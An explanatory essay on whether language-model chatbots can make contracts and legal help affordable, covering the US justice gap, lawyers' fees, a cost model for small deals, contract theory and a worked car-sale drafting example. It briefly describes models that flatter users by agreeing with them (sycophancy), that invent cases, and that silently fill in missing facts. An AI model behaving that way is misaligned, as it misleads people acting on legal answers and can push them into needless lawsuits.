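# Whether language models can make contracts and legal help affordable, and the risks of relying on them

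## Why many people go without legal help

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers and documents on request. Most people use one through a chatbot like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and many now ask it legal questions, such as what a clause in a lease means, how to word a contract for a small job, or what to do about a lawsuit. In the *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, 24% of US adults had already used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. Many of these people would not have hired a lawyer anyway, and price is a major reason.

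*Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a debt suit over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed. A quarter of her wages were taken for more than eight weeks. Suppose a lawyer could have handled the suit in five hours by reading the claim, filing an answer and attending one hearing. Clio's *How much should I charge as a lawyer?* (2026) puts the average Michigan rate at $305 an hour, so the work would cost $1,525. At the $525 an hour that the State Bar of Michigan's *2026 Economics of Law Short Report Now Available* (2026) gives for consumer lawyers, it would cost $2,625. Virginia hospitals that garnished patients' wages in 2017 (that is, had employers pay over part of them) took an average of $2,783 per patient, according to The Journalist's Resource. On a debt of that size, the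 lawyer would cost between about half the sum in dispute and nearly all of it, and the client would owe the hourly bill whether or not the defence worked.

### Losing by default

Most people sued over a debt never reply to the court. The case begins when a creditor, or a company that bought the debt for a fraction of its value, files a claim. In many states, the person sued must then file a written answer by a tight deadline, and sometimes pay hundreds of dollars in fees, before the court will set a hearing date. If they don't answer, the court can enter a default judgment, which means the plaintiff wins without anyone examining the merits. The plaintiff may then garnish wages, take money from a bank account or put a lien on property. The debt can also keep growing. Massachusetts, for example, allows 12% interest a year on judgments, as GBH reported in *Consumer debt collection cases spike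 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026).

*How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that, in the places with data, courts resolved more than 70% of debt suits by default judgment over the 2010s. *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2022) put the share as high as 82%, in a year when businesses sued one US adult in 50 over unpaid debts. The National Center for State Courts noted that only 4% of defendants in Oregon debt cases file an answer. Nearly all plaintiffs have lawyers, but fewer than 4% of defendants do. The number of cases is also growing. St. Louis County, Missouri, had about twice as many debt filings in 2025 as in 2019.

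Many people who don't answer debt suits no doubt owe the money, but the companies suing them don't always document their claims fully. Researchers at Princeton's Debt Collection Lab examined a random sample of 88 suits that debt buyers brought in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022. They found none in which the buyer had supplied all the documents the state requires, according to The Journalist's Resource, yet the buyer won most of the suits by default. A short answer asking for the paperwork might have changed some of those results. Defendants with lawyers win or settle more often, according to evidence that Pew Charitable Trusts collected in 2020, though part of that difference probably reflects which defendants manage to find a lawyer.

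### The size of the gap

The justice gap is the difference between the civil legal problems people have and the legal help they get. The best-known measurement of it is American. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), through which Congress funds civil legal aid, commissioned a national survey of more than 5,000 adults in 2021. In *The Justice Gap* (2022) it reported that low-income Americans, meaning those in households at or below 125% of the poverty line, got no legal help or not enough for 92% of the problems that substantially affected them. The arithmetic behind that number matters. People sought no legal help at all for 75% of these problems. They sought it for the other 25%, and in about 66% of those cases they did not get all they needed:

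0.75 + (0.25 × 0.66) ≈ 0.92

About four-fifths of the 92% consists of problems that nobody took to a lawyer, for whatever reason, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole figure to lawyers' prices. In the same survey, people with incomes at or above 400% of the poverty line ($111,000 or more for a family of four) went without enough legal help for 78% of their substantial problems, though that estimate rests on only 320 problems. Some of those people presumably resolved the matter well by themselves.

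Cost is still a major reason. Among low-income people who had left at least one problem without legal help, 46% gave cost as a reason. Lack of knowledge seems at least as important. For 74% of their problems, respondents either thought that a lawyer could not help or were not sure. In *Legal Markets*, Gillian Hadfield (2019) cites a New York study in which 4% of people said they had a legal problem when asked in those words, but 47% said yes when asked about specific troubles such as eviction or child support. Cheaper lawyers would do little for people who do not realize that their problem is legal. A chatbot may help a bit more, because they can ask it about a letter from their landlord without first deciding what kind of problem it is.

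No newer survey has replaced this one. In April 2026, *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) still gave 92% as the Legal Services Corporation's latest figure.

Court records offer a second measure: the share of cases with a self-represented litigant, meaning a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in American usage). About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases that reach US state courts each year involve at least one, according to Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) repeats the proportion, but it comes from a 2015 study. The figure also includes cases in which only one side lacks a lawyer, such as a debt suit by a company with a lawyer against a borrower without one. In federal civil courts the share was much lower, 27% for the years 2000 to 2019.

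In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, cites surveys in which Americans sought no redress for nearly 30% of their legal needs. This is consistent with the 92% figure, because a tenant who argues with the landlord alone and wins counts toward the 92% but not the 30%. Comparisons with other countries are harder, but Bibas adds that in most of them, people who are not lawyers help with much of that 30%. In many Latin American countries, for example, *notarios* handle simpler legal matters.

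### Where the price comes from

The average US lawyer charged $362 an hour in 2026, and $384 for contract work, according to Clio. Lawyers' rates were already high in 2016, and from the start of that year to mid-2026 they rose about 45%, not much more than the roughly 40% rise in consumer prices. When Hadfield wrote, nearly 40% of Americans could not cover an unexpected expense of $400, which today pays for a little over an hour of a lawyer's time.

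Much of the cost comes from lawyers fitting their work to each client and each set of facts, which makes sense when a great deal of money is at stake. Bibas estimates that the American system works well for disputes of perhaps $50,000 and up. In smaller disputes, the fee soon exceeds what the client could gain. In a 2013 survey that Hadfield cites, lawyers estimated that a typical contract or employment case that goes to trial costs each side about $90,000. Very few cases go that far, but a threat to sue is credible only if the person making it could pay to carry it out. Contingency fees, under which the lawyer takes a share of the winnings (usually a third), help some plaintiffs but not defendants, who have no winnings to share. A survey of Wisconsin contingency lawyers found that they turned away about two-thirds of the people who approached them.

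Clients also find it hard to compare lawyers. Legal work is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after they receive it. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains that a legal outcome depends on many small decisions, and a client who won may have won in spite of the lawyer. People therefore rely on signs such as the lawyer's law school. Hourly billing makes comparison harder, because clients do not know in advance how many hours a matter will take. Flat fees would let people compare prices. In Phoenix in 1978, nearly 80% of lawyers quoted flat fees for routine work such as simple wills, but by 2017 flat fees made up less than 16% of billing arrangements nationally.

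US states also forbid the unauthorised practice of law (UPL), which means doing legal work for others without a licence. Many of these rules distinguish legal information, which states the law in general, from legal advice, which applies it to one person's facts. For example, "Tenants in this state have a right to a written notice" is information, while "your notice is invalid, so don't move out" is advice. Licensing helps protect buyers from incompetent sellers when they cannot judge quality themselves, but it also means that a routine form requires the same expensively trained person as a complicated trial.

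Most states also restrict who may own a law firm or share in its fees, and Hadfield thinks this matters a great deal. Her evidence in *More Markets, More Justice* (2019) comes from Clio's 2017 billing data on about forty thousand customers, mostly small firms. In an average eight-hour day their lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work, sent bills for 1.9 and collected payment for 1.6. Clients paid about $260 an hour. Spread over the whole day, that is

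$260 × 1.6 ÷ 8 = $52

an hour, out of which the firm still had to pay rent, staff and insurance. The rest of the day went mainly on administration and on finding clients. Because only lawyers may own these firms, Hadfield argues, the firms stay tiny, and each lawyer ends up running a small business badly. A large company could take over the billing and marketing and sell advice at $30 to $50 an hour. That last figure is a projection, and Hadfield discloses a seat on the advisory council of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online and would gain from such a change.

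Newer data don't quite fit this account. Clio's *Law Firm Key Performance Indicators* reports that in 2025 lawyers worked 3.0 billable hours a day, invoiced 2.6 and collected payment for 2.4. At that year's average rate of roughly $350, the same calculation gives about $105 per working hour. Small firms seem to have become much more efficient, and a lawyer's revenue per working hour has doubled, yet the hourly price rose by about a third. Clients may now need fewer hours for the same job, which these figures would not capture, and Clio's customers in 2025 are not the same firms as in 2017. Still, the efficiency gain has not led to a lower rate, which fits the argument of Curl and colleagues that AI will not cut prices by itself.

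### Disputes and deals

People who go without legal help fall into two groups, and cheap help would do different things for each. The Michigan woman was in a dispute that someone else had started, and the court set the deadlines, so she would lose if she did nothing.

Other people go without legal help on a deal they might make. For example, a homeowner might have an empty garage and a neighbour who would pay $100 a month to store a car in it. Two hours of a lawyer's time at Clio's contract rate would cost $768, out of a year's rent of $1,200. Economists call this a transaction cost, meaning the cost of making and enforcing a deal, apart from the price of the thing traded. The neighbours will either agree informally or drop the idea, and neither outcome leads to a lawsuit or a survey response, so there is little evidence on this group. Hadfield points out that legal-needs surveys deal almost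 entirely with problems that have already arisen. Large companies routinely consult lawyers before they sign anything, but the few available figures suggest that ordinary people rarely do. Americans, including those who run small businesses as sole owners or partners, buy an average of about 1.3 hours of legal help a year. In a 2014 industry survey, 60% of small businesses had dealt with legal problems without seeking legal help.

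Before chatbots, both groups had the same few substitutes. A handshake agreement is free, but it works only as long as both sides remember it the same way. A template is a ready-made contract or court form with blanks to fill in, either on paper or in a web tool like those LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer sell. Templates are cheap and often good enough for standard matters, but whoever fills in the blanks has to understand them. New York's tick-box form for answering a debt suit asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the plaintiff's unreasonable delay. Curl and colleagues use the form to show that even simplified forms can be far from plain language. A friend who knows the word might explain it. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with that form, it had to go to court over whether they were breaking the licensing rules.

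Legal aid is the only substitute that provides a real lawyer. It is free, but in 2026 a family of four qualifies for help funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) only with an income of $41,250 or less, and the organisations that LSC funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask. People who didn't qualify, and many who did, were left to do nothing. LSC asked Congress for $2.14 billion for 2027, compared with $540 million for 2026. In April, the White House proposed ending the grants.

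### What a chatbot does with a legal question

A tenant might type, "My landlord won't give back my deposit. What can I do?" The program breaks the text into short pieces called tokens. It then uses patterns learned in training to calculate how likely each possible next token is, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The training text includes statutes and court decisions, but also forum posts and out-of-date advice pages. Further training, in which people or other models rate sample answers, steers the program towards clear, useful replies. This process does not look up the law. Many chatbots can now run a search first and use the pages they find to write the answer, which helps if the search finds the right state's current rules.

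The process explains why the answer reads well and where it tends to go wrong. Deposit rules differ from state to state, and the tenant has not named one. A lawyer would ask which state applies, but a model may assume one instead of asking. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 experiment in which models silently filled in missing details 41.1% of the time. A model can also produce a hallucination, a confident statement that is false or made up, such as a court case that does not exist, because an invented case name can be as probable a string of words as a real one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe or want, so it may simply agree with a tenant who is sure of being in the right. These errors do more damage when there is overreliance, which means acting on a model's answer more readily than its accuracy warrants.

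A person who wants some protection against this but cannot afford to have a lawyer do the whole job can pay for limited review, in which a lawyer only checks the document or the answer. For the garage rental, an hour of this would cost $384 at Clio's average rate for contract work, or nearly four months' rent.

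## When cheaper legal help makes a deal possible

An hour with a lawyer would cost the neighbours with the garage nearly four months' rent, so they will probably do without one. Whether they should still go ahead depends on what could go wrong and how much it would cost them. A deal is worth making when

gain − cost of legal help − (chance of a loss × size of the loss) > 0

The gain is how much better off the two sides are in total with the deal than without it. The part in brackets is the expected loss from a bad contract, meaning the average loss if they made the same deal many times. Paying for legal help raises the cost but lowers the chance of a loss.

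Legal help is largely a fixed cost, so high fees prevent the smallest deals first. A lawyer has to ask much the same questions about the rental of a $1,000 machine as about a $20,000 one, and spends roughly the same hours on both. Either contract has to settle who pays for damage, when the machine comes back, and what happens if the rent doesn't arrive. A $1,000 fee is 5% of a $20,000 gain from a deal, but it is more than a $900 gain.

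### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a caterer owns ovens and tables that sit unused during the week, and a cook starting a business wants to rent them. The deal would leave them $900 better off in total, with $6,000 at risk if it goes wrong, for example if the ovens come back ruined and they disagree about who should pay. They can shake hands on it, hire a lawyer, fill in a template or ask a language model for a draft.

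| How they agree | Cost | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | $0 | 20% | $1,200 | −$300 |
| Lawyer | $1,000 | 2% | $120 | −$220 |
| Template | $20 | 12% | $720 | +$160 |
| Language model | $50 of their time | 8% | $480 | +$370 |

If the handshake and the lawyer were the only choices, the two would do better to leave the ovens idle, because the handshake is too risky and the lawyer, who would remove nearly all of the risk, charges more than the deal is worth. Either of the cheap options, the template or the language model's draft, makes the rental worthwhile, so the deal doesn't depend on having a language model. The model's draft improves the result by $210.

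That improvement depends heavily on the 8%. If the chance of a loss were above about 14%, using the model's draft would be worse than making no deal at all:

($900 − $50) ÷ $6,000 ≈ 14.2%

The model's draft beats the template only if it keeps the risk below 11.5%. Each extra percentage point costs $60, so a few overlooked mistakes would use up the $210. Real figures for these percentages are hard to find. Nenadic (2026) notes in *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* that there is still little evidence on how people use AI to draft contracts.

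The ranking also changes with the size of the deal. If the gain and the sum at risk grow in proportion while the cost of each option stays the same, the lawyer becomes the best choice once the deal is about 2.6 times as large, with a gain of roughly $2,400 and $16,000 at risk. The smallest gain that justifies a lawyer is about $1,150, while a template or a model's draft is worthwhile from about $100. Cheap help makes the deals in between possible, but on these numbers a template does this as well as a model. The case for the model is stronger when no template fits the deal.

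The table adds the two people's results together, so it doesn't show how the risk is divided. The caterer owns the ovens and may bear most of it. If the caterer also spends the $50 of time and faces the whole expected loss of $480, the rental has to bring the caterer at least $530 of the $900. With an even split of $450 each, the caterer would lose $80 on average and should refuse. Whenever the total is positive, some rent suits both of them, but they have to notice that the risk is uneven and set the rent accordingly.

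### What the chatbot replaces

In *Generative Contracts*, Williams (2025) compares the options for two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who want to sell and buy a used car for $5,000. If they only shake hands, a court will generally not enforce the deal, because the commercial code that US states have adopted requires something in writing for a sale of goods for $500 or more. They could write the contract themselves for free, but neither has done it before. They could also use a form from the state's motor vehicle office. A consumer lawyer charges hundreds of dollars an hour, while the version of ChatGPT that Williams used cost $20 a month.

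Williams expects people to turn to chatbots first for deals valuable enough to justify a written contract but not a lawyer. Most of these people weren't hiring lawyers before, so the chatbot will mainly replace handshakes and forms. A template is therefore usually the fairest comparison for a model's draft, as in the caterer's case. Comparing the draft's price with a lawyer's bill exaggerates the saving.

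Unlike a form, a chatbot can suggest new terms when one party objects. The first draft sold Alice's car "as is", which would have left Bob to pay for any later repairs. After ChatGPT explained the clause, Bob objected, and ChatGPT suggested a thirty-day warranty under which Alice would pay for undisclosed defects up to $1,000. Williams wrote both characters' parts, so the exercise shows what the tool can do for people who ask good questions, but real buyers may never ask what "as is" means.

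Small organisations seem willing to use cheap drafting tools. Nenadic and colleagues found that 18% of the privacy policies on Swiss websites came from contract generators, web tools that assemble a document from standard clauses. Smaller sites were more likely to use them. People still pay for lawyers when the stakes are higher. Nenadic mentions a man in Florida who used ChatGPT to sell his home and a New York Times journalist who ran a similar experiment. Both hired a lawyer to review the contract, which is consistent with the sum above for something as expensive as a house.

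### Contracts with gaps

Even a good lawyer leaves the caterer in the example with a 2% risk, partly because nobody can foresee everything. Economists call a contract complete if it sets out each side's rights and duties in every possible future, which no real contract does. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) traces this research to Herbert Simon, who in 1951 described employment as an incomplete contract. An employer hires someone without listing every task that may come up, and the two work out the rest as they go.

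The front-end costs of contracting come before signing, when the parties think of what might happen and put it into words. Back-end costs come later, when one party has to gather evidence and prove that the other broke the agreement. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) worked out mathematically that the best contract covers only a limited number of situations if there are even small front-end costs, but is complete if there are only back-end costs, however large.

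Rinehart explains the result with the example of a contract that pays for work according to ten grades of quality. Adding an eleventh grade means writing rules that separate it from the grades around it, and the number of these distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. The benefit is small because the new grade matters only for the few jobs that fall into it. On the back end, by contrast, the parties pay only to prove what actually happened.

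If this is right, language models should lead to fuller contracts because they make clauses so cheap to write, but not to complete ones as long as any front-end cost remains. Rinehart also points out that a clause is worth little without evidence. A contract can make the cook liable for scratched ovens, but the caterer still needs photographs of them from before the rental.

Wording may not be the expensive part of making a contract. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol) negotiate a contract in which one supplied meals to the other over eleven weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices fluctuated, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts had a clause for what should happen if something went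 wrong, although such clauses could have made the deals better. With little or no uncertainty, every pairing of models reached deals that on average benefited both sides. In one of the two most uncertain versions, only three of nine pairings did. Overall, 15.1% of accepted deals left one side worse off than no deal.

The models included such clauses when the researchers told them to, but the contracts were hardly any more likely to hold up. Cheap drafting alone didn't produce good contracts, which also seem to have needed foresight about what to write. But these models were bargaining with each other, and a caterer who has seen ovens come back broken would know to ask about damage.

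Gaps in contracts might also become less costly. If a dispute arises over something the contract doesn't cover, a judge may have to supply the missing term, and lawyers have long suspected that judges guess. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time and experienced lawyers 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual term.

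Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could name a model in the contract for this purpose and run the draft through it before they sign. They could then see how the model would fill each gap and change whatever they disliked, which would leave fewer accidental gaps. This costs almost nothing, so the caterer and the cook could do it too. But somebody had thought to write every term hidden in the experiment, and a gap that nobody thought about may be harder to fill correctly. Arbel and Hoffman are also wary of using a model for one-off deals between people with different customs. One of their examples is a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether a Passover booking included a second Seder. In such cases they would use a model only if the parties had agreed to it.

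### Cheaper contracts and cheaper lawsuits

Language models also make it cheaper to sue, which has the opposite effect. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, calls these the contracting effect and the litigation effect, and illustrates them with Quincy, who buys a used van from Genevieve. Quincy can pay a lawyer to settle in advance who pays for problems such as a dead battery or worn tires. Quincy covers the most likely and expensive problems first, and stops when the next clause would cost more than it is likely to save.

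Through the contracting effect, cheaper drafting moves that stopping point further out, so the contract covers more and fewer disputes arise. Through the litigation effect, cheaper lawsuits make each gap less costly to leave open, so Quincy may write less and argue later, and the two parties are less likely to settle a dispute out of court.

The reason for fewer settlements is simple arithmetic. Suppose the van breaks down and a court might award Quincy an amount J. Quincy puts the chance of winning at P_Q, and Genevieve puts it at P_G. Going to trial would cost them C_Q and C_G. They can agree on a settlement S only if

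P_Q × J − C_Q ≤ S ≤ P_G × J + C_G

Suppose Quincy is suing Genevieve for $4,000. Quincy thinks the chance of winning is 60%, while Genevieve thinks Quincy's chance is 50%. The least Quincy would accept to settle is the amount Quincy expects to win minus the cost of a trial, and the most Genevieve would pay is the amount she expects to lose plus the cost of a trial. If a trial costs each of them $1,000, Quincy will accept anything above $1,400 and Genevieve will pay up to $3,000, so they can settle for an amount in between. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $100 each, Quincy wants at least $2,300 and Genevieve will pay no more than $2,100, so they go to court.

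This happens only because they disagree about the odds. If both put the chance at 50%, some settlement would suit them both at any trial cost above zero. A chatbot that gave both an accurate forecast would therefore help them settle, while a sycophantic one that told each they had a strong case would make settling harder.

More lawsuits are not always bad. If the van had needed only a $1,000 repair and a trial cost $1,000, Quincy would have gained nothing by suing, and Genevieve could have ignored the threat. If a trial cost $100, the threat would be credible. Some of the new disputes would be valid claims that people used to drop, and a cook who knows that the caterer could afford to sue has more reason to look after the ovens. According to Thompson, baseless claims could become more or less common, depending on whether filing a claim or defending against one gets cheaper faster.

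Thompson expected the contracting effect to be stronger in commercial property and large construction projects, where almost any gap is expensive, and the litigation effect to be stronger in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. One-off trades should also gain more from fuller contracts than long relationships do, because people who deal with each other regularly can renegotiate. The caterer's rental to a stranger should therefore gain more than the neighbours' garage agreement. But these predictions depend on the two effects being about equally strong, and Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, calls the overall balance difficult to predict. The prediction is clearest for accidents between strangers, who have no contract to improve. Only the litigation effect applies to them, so lawsuits should increase unless courts respond by raising filing fees.

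### Contracts that become vaguer

Cheaper lawsuits may change the wording of contracts as well as their length. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2005) argued that parties who can litigate cheaply should use vague terms like "best efforts" more often and let a court decide what they mean if there is a dispute. The parties then don't have to define everything in advance.

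In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman predicts that companies will respond to customers' use of chatbots by writing contracts with vaguer grounds for refusing claims. A customer can paste a precise exclusion from an insurance policy into a chatbot and ask for reasons why it doesn't apply. A standard like "reasonable wear and tear" is harder to attack, because the argument depends on facts that the company knows better than the customer. Hoffman also expects companies to make the claims procedure stricter, with short deadlines for giving notice and more required paperwork, so that many claims fail before anyone considers whether they are valid.

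Letters may lose their force too. Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose rent rose from $1,389 to $1,395 days after she complained about broken laundry machines. She used ChatGPT to write a letter that cited the city's rent-stabilisation code, and the landlord fixed the machines. A well-drafted letter used to suggest that the sender had money for a lawyer and would persist. Once anyone can produce one for free, landlords will probably look for better evidence that a tenant will persist, such as a filed complaint. A letter's force would then depend on the housing agency or small claims court the tenant could turn to.

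Hoffman offers this as a guess about where things are heading, and there are no data yet on whether companies are rewriting their contracts this way. In *Rational Contract Design*, Thomas gives reason for caution about the whole approach, since practising lawyers have hardly heard of the trade-off between front-end and back-end costs and the theory leaves out how people actually negotiate. Hoffman's argument also depends on one side writing the contract for thousands of others, whereas the caterer and the cook write theirs together and neither has a large number of customers to fend off.

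### Cheaper documents and cheaper results

Curl and colleagues dispute an assumption behind most of this reasoning, that cheaper legal work makes it cheaper to get what people want from it. They distinguish outputs, such as a drafted contract or a filed motion, from outcomes, such as a closed deal or a resolved dispute. AI makes outputs cheaper, but they see three bottlenecks between outputs and outcomes: regulation, competition between opponents, and the time humans need to make decisions.

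Regulation can keep these tools from people who would benefit from them. Companies risk lawsuits for the unauthorised practice of law if they offer legal help through software, so they may limit their products or stay out of the market.

Lawsuits are competitive, so the outcome depends on how good each side's work is relative to the other's. If both sides can write twice as many motions for the same money, each has to read and answer twice as many, and neither is closer to winning. Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands relevant documents to the other. Computers made searching documents much faster, which could have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search. Each side could also push the other towards a settlement by demanding too many documents or handing over too many. Among Fortune 200 companies,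 average spending on cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

This evidence is suggestive at most. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what digitisation caused, and large companies in expensive lawsuits are very different from two people in a dispute over an oven. Their evidence on contracts can also be interpreted in more than one way. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, but the legal scholar John Coates argues that the extra pages were useful responses to new legal risks.

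The third bottleneck is human time. Judges can decide only so many cases, and if they hand more of them to assistants, the quality of the decisions may fall. With contracts, the limit is how quickly the parties can understand what they are signing, even if a model can draft fifty excellent clauses in a minute.

### Where the bottlenecks matter

A simple will has no opposing party, so there is no arms race. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, said in a reply to readers that AI will probably make this kind of work cheaper. The person making the will still has to read it, but it can be short.

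Simple sales and rentals are similar, because both sides want the deal to happen. In these deals, the time people spend matters more than competition. Most of the $50 in the caterer's example is the value of time spent describing the deal and checking the draft. If the pair value their time at $25 an hour, a contract that took them about eight extra hours to understand would cancel the model's $210 advantage over the template. So people making small deals should ask for a short contract that covers the few things most likely to go wrong.

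A contested negotiation, such as one over a shop lease with a landlord who has a lawyer, lies somewhere in between. Each side can use a model to look for advantages in the wording, and the other side then has to check every change. But Curl and colleagues note that people negotiate contracts before any dispute exists, so good drafting can make both sides better off, for example by making whoever can do a repair most cheaply responsible for it.

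The arms-race argument is strongest in litigation, but even there it depends on where each side starts. One reader of the newsletter objected that an arms race cancels out only if both sides begin equally armed, and most people of modest means have no lawyer at all. The objection seems right for the first step of a lawsuit. A debt collector usually wins because the borrower never answers the lawsuit. A borrower who files an answer with a chatbot's help makes the collector prove the claim, and better software on the collector's side doesn't undo that. But that software may well help the collector reply faster and more persuasively, so the borrower's advantage probably shrinks at each later stage.

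Health insurance is one example of how much room there may be for that first step. When insurers refused claims for in-network care under Affordable Care Act plans in 2023, fewer than 1% of patients appealed, and most of those who did won, according to figures Hoffman cites. Some of the patients who didn't appeal presumably had weaker cases. Hoffman also cites the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who warns that insurers can use AI too, to predict from past claims which patients won't appeal.

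AI can also lower what clients pay their lawyers. Thompson cites research in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32%. If the caterer's lawyer worked a third faster and cut the fee from $1,000 to $750, the rental would become worth making with a lawyer, with a net gain of $30. Curl and colleagues add that AI could take over some of the billing and administration that fills much of a small firm's day. However, lawyers may keep the gains from either kind of time saving, so clients can't count on lower fees. One reader of the newsletter described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a document and paid a lawyer only to review it, for a fraction of what the friend had paid for full help with a similar matter.

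## Drafting, reading and negotiating a contract with a language model

Paying a lawyer only to review a document saves money if the chatbot's draft needs few repairs. To see what a layperson could get, Williams used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, to take Alice and Bob through the whole sale of Alice's used car, for which they had already agreed on $5,000. The drafts date from June 2023, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But most of the problems in this contract came from what Alice and Bob asked for and what they left out, which a better model can only partly correct.

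### Drafting a car sale

Alice and Bob first asked ChatGPT what kind of contract they needed for the sale of a car between friends in California. It suggested a bill of sale with a description of the car, including its identification number and mileage, the price and method of payment, both people's names and addresses, and any special terms. It added that Alice would have to send the state a notice of transfer within five days to avoid being responsible for what happened to the car afterwards.

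The list was good but omitted the recent smog certificate that California generally requires the seller of a car this old to provide. A chatbot is a quick way to learn that such rules exist, but the motor vehicle department's website is the place to check them. The department also offers a free bill of sale form. If Bob is paying in full, accepts the car as it is and drives it away the same day, he and the seller need only that form.

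To get a draft, they gave ChatGPT the state, their names and addresses, the price, and the car's make, model, year, colour, identification number and mileage. Within seconds it produced a bill of sale with five short clauses. Bob would pay in full at the time of sale, and Alice would then hand over the car and the signed title certificate. The other clauses described the car, made the sale "as is", chose California law and confirmed that each person had received a copy. Neither had asked for an "as is" sale, but they had told ChatGPT nothing about the car's condition or what should happen if it broke down, so it used a common term, which happened to favour Alice.

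A fuller request would cover the points on which people later fall out. With some invented details, it might read:

> Write a short bill of sale for California. I am selling my 2014 Honda Civic to a friend for $5,000. It has done 100,000 miles, the air conditioning is broken, and I know of no other faults. My friend will collect the car on Saturday and pay by bank transfer within ten days. If the money doesn't arrive, I want the car back. If the engine fails in the first month, I will pay up to $1,000 towards the repair. Before you start, ask me about anything important I have left out, and tell me which official forms we need.

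The last sentence is there because models often fill in missing details without marking them. Alice can type in the names and addresses herself at the end.

After reading the draft, Bob realised that he could not pay until his next payday, and Alice agreed to let him take the car at once and pay within ten days. ChatGPT rewrote the payment clause to match, with Alice handing over both the car and the signed title when they signed. The contract still had no clause covering non-payment. If Bob didn't pay, Alice could sue for the $5,000, but she would already have given up the car and the title, which were her best security.

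ChatGPT had done what they asked. A lawyer would probably have asked Alice whether she wanted to give up the title before Bob paid. The simplest solution is for Bob to collect the car after payday, which needs no drafting. If he needs it sooner, a ready-made instalment agreement is a better starting point than a bill of sale with extra time to pay added, because its author expected some buyers not to pay.

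The warranty that replaced the "as is" clause has similar gaps. It covers up to $1,000 of repairs for defects that Alice had not disclosed, but the contract doesn't list the ones she did disclose, so if the clutch fails, it won't show whether she had told Bob about the problem. It is also unclear whether Bob could deduct the cost of a repair from the price if the car broke down before he had paid. The new clause replaced the entire old one, including Alice's disclaimer of all other warranties, so the $1,000 limit may not apply to every claim Bob could make. The missing disclaimer matters less for a private seller than for a dealer, because US sales law implies a promise of ordinary quality mainly when the seller trades in such goods.

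ChatGPT would presumably have filled these gaps if asked, whereas a web form offers only the terms that a company like LegalZoom wrote in advance.

Before they sign, Alice and Bob should read the whole final version, because ChatGPT changed it one clause at a time and a change to one clause can contradict another. They should check the names, the identification number and the mileage against the registration papers. A court can enforce a sale at this price only if there is a written document signed by the person being sued, so both of them should sign the contract and keep a copy.

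Compulsory terms matter more in other contracts, such as residential leases. A lease must follow state rules on deposits, notice and other matters, and a model may produce a clause that is common nationally but forbidden in the tenant's state. If a state agency, court or bar association publishes a lease, it is a better starting point than a model's draft, and a chatbot can explain it.

### How good the drafts are

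Williams had GPT-4 write thirteen kinds of contract, including leases, an employment agreement, a nondisclosure agreement and a partnership agreement, each from a short request in plain language. Most of the drafts were one or two pages long and contained less legal jargon than usual, and Williams thought a court would almost certainly enforce them. They also had mistakes. The commercial lease had nothing on subletting, and the service agreement required the gardener to carry workers' compensation insurance, which is odd for someone who may have no employees. The consulting agreement was supposed to be with Alice Apple, but the draft named the consultant as Alice Brown at the top and on the signature line.

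Williams rated these contracts below similar ones by lawyers but probably above a handshake, though this was one law professor's opinion of thirteen documents. A larger test followed in September 2025 from LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group that the lawyer Anna Guo started. The legal technology site LawNext reported that Guo and colleagues gave thirty drafting tasks to thirteen AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3% and the worst 44%, while the best lawyer scored 70%. The best tool produced 22 reliable drafts and the best lawyer 21, and chance could easily move either score by ten points or more.

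According to HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, two language models judged each draft. A draft passed if it followed the instructions without making unstated assumptions, got the facts right and applied the correct legal principles. Lawyers decided the cases where the models disagreed and spot-checked others. HumanSignal sells the software that Guo's team used for the scoring. Judging drafts this way saves lawyers a lot of time, but a mistake that both models missed would usually have gone uncorrected, and language models may be more likely to miss the kinds of mistakes that other language models make.

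The test was also designed for lawyers. Practising lawyers contributed the tasks, and one criterion for a useful draft was whether it reduced a lawyer's editing. Nobody tested whether a car seller could describe a deal well enough to get a reliable draft, or could tell whether a draft was reliable.

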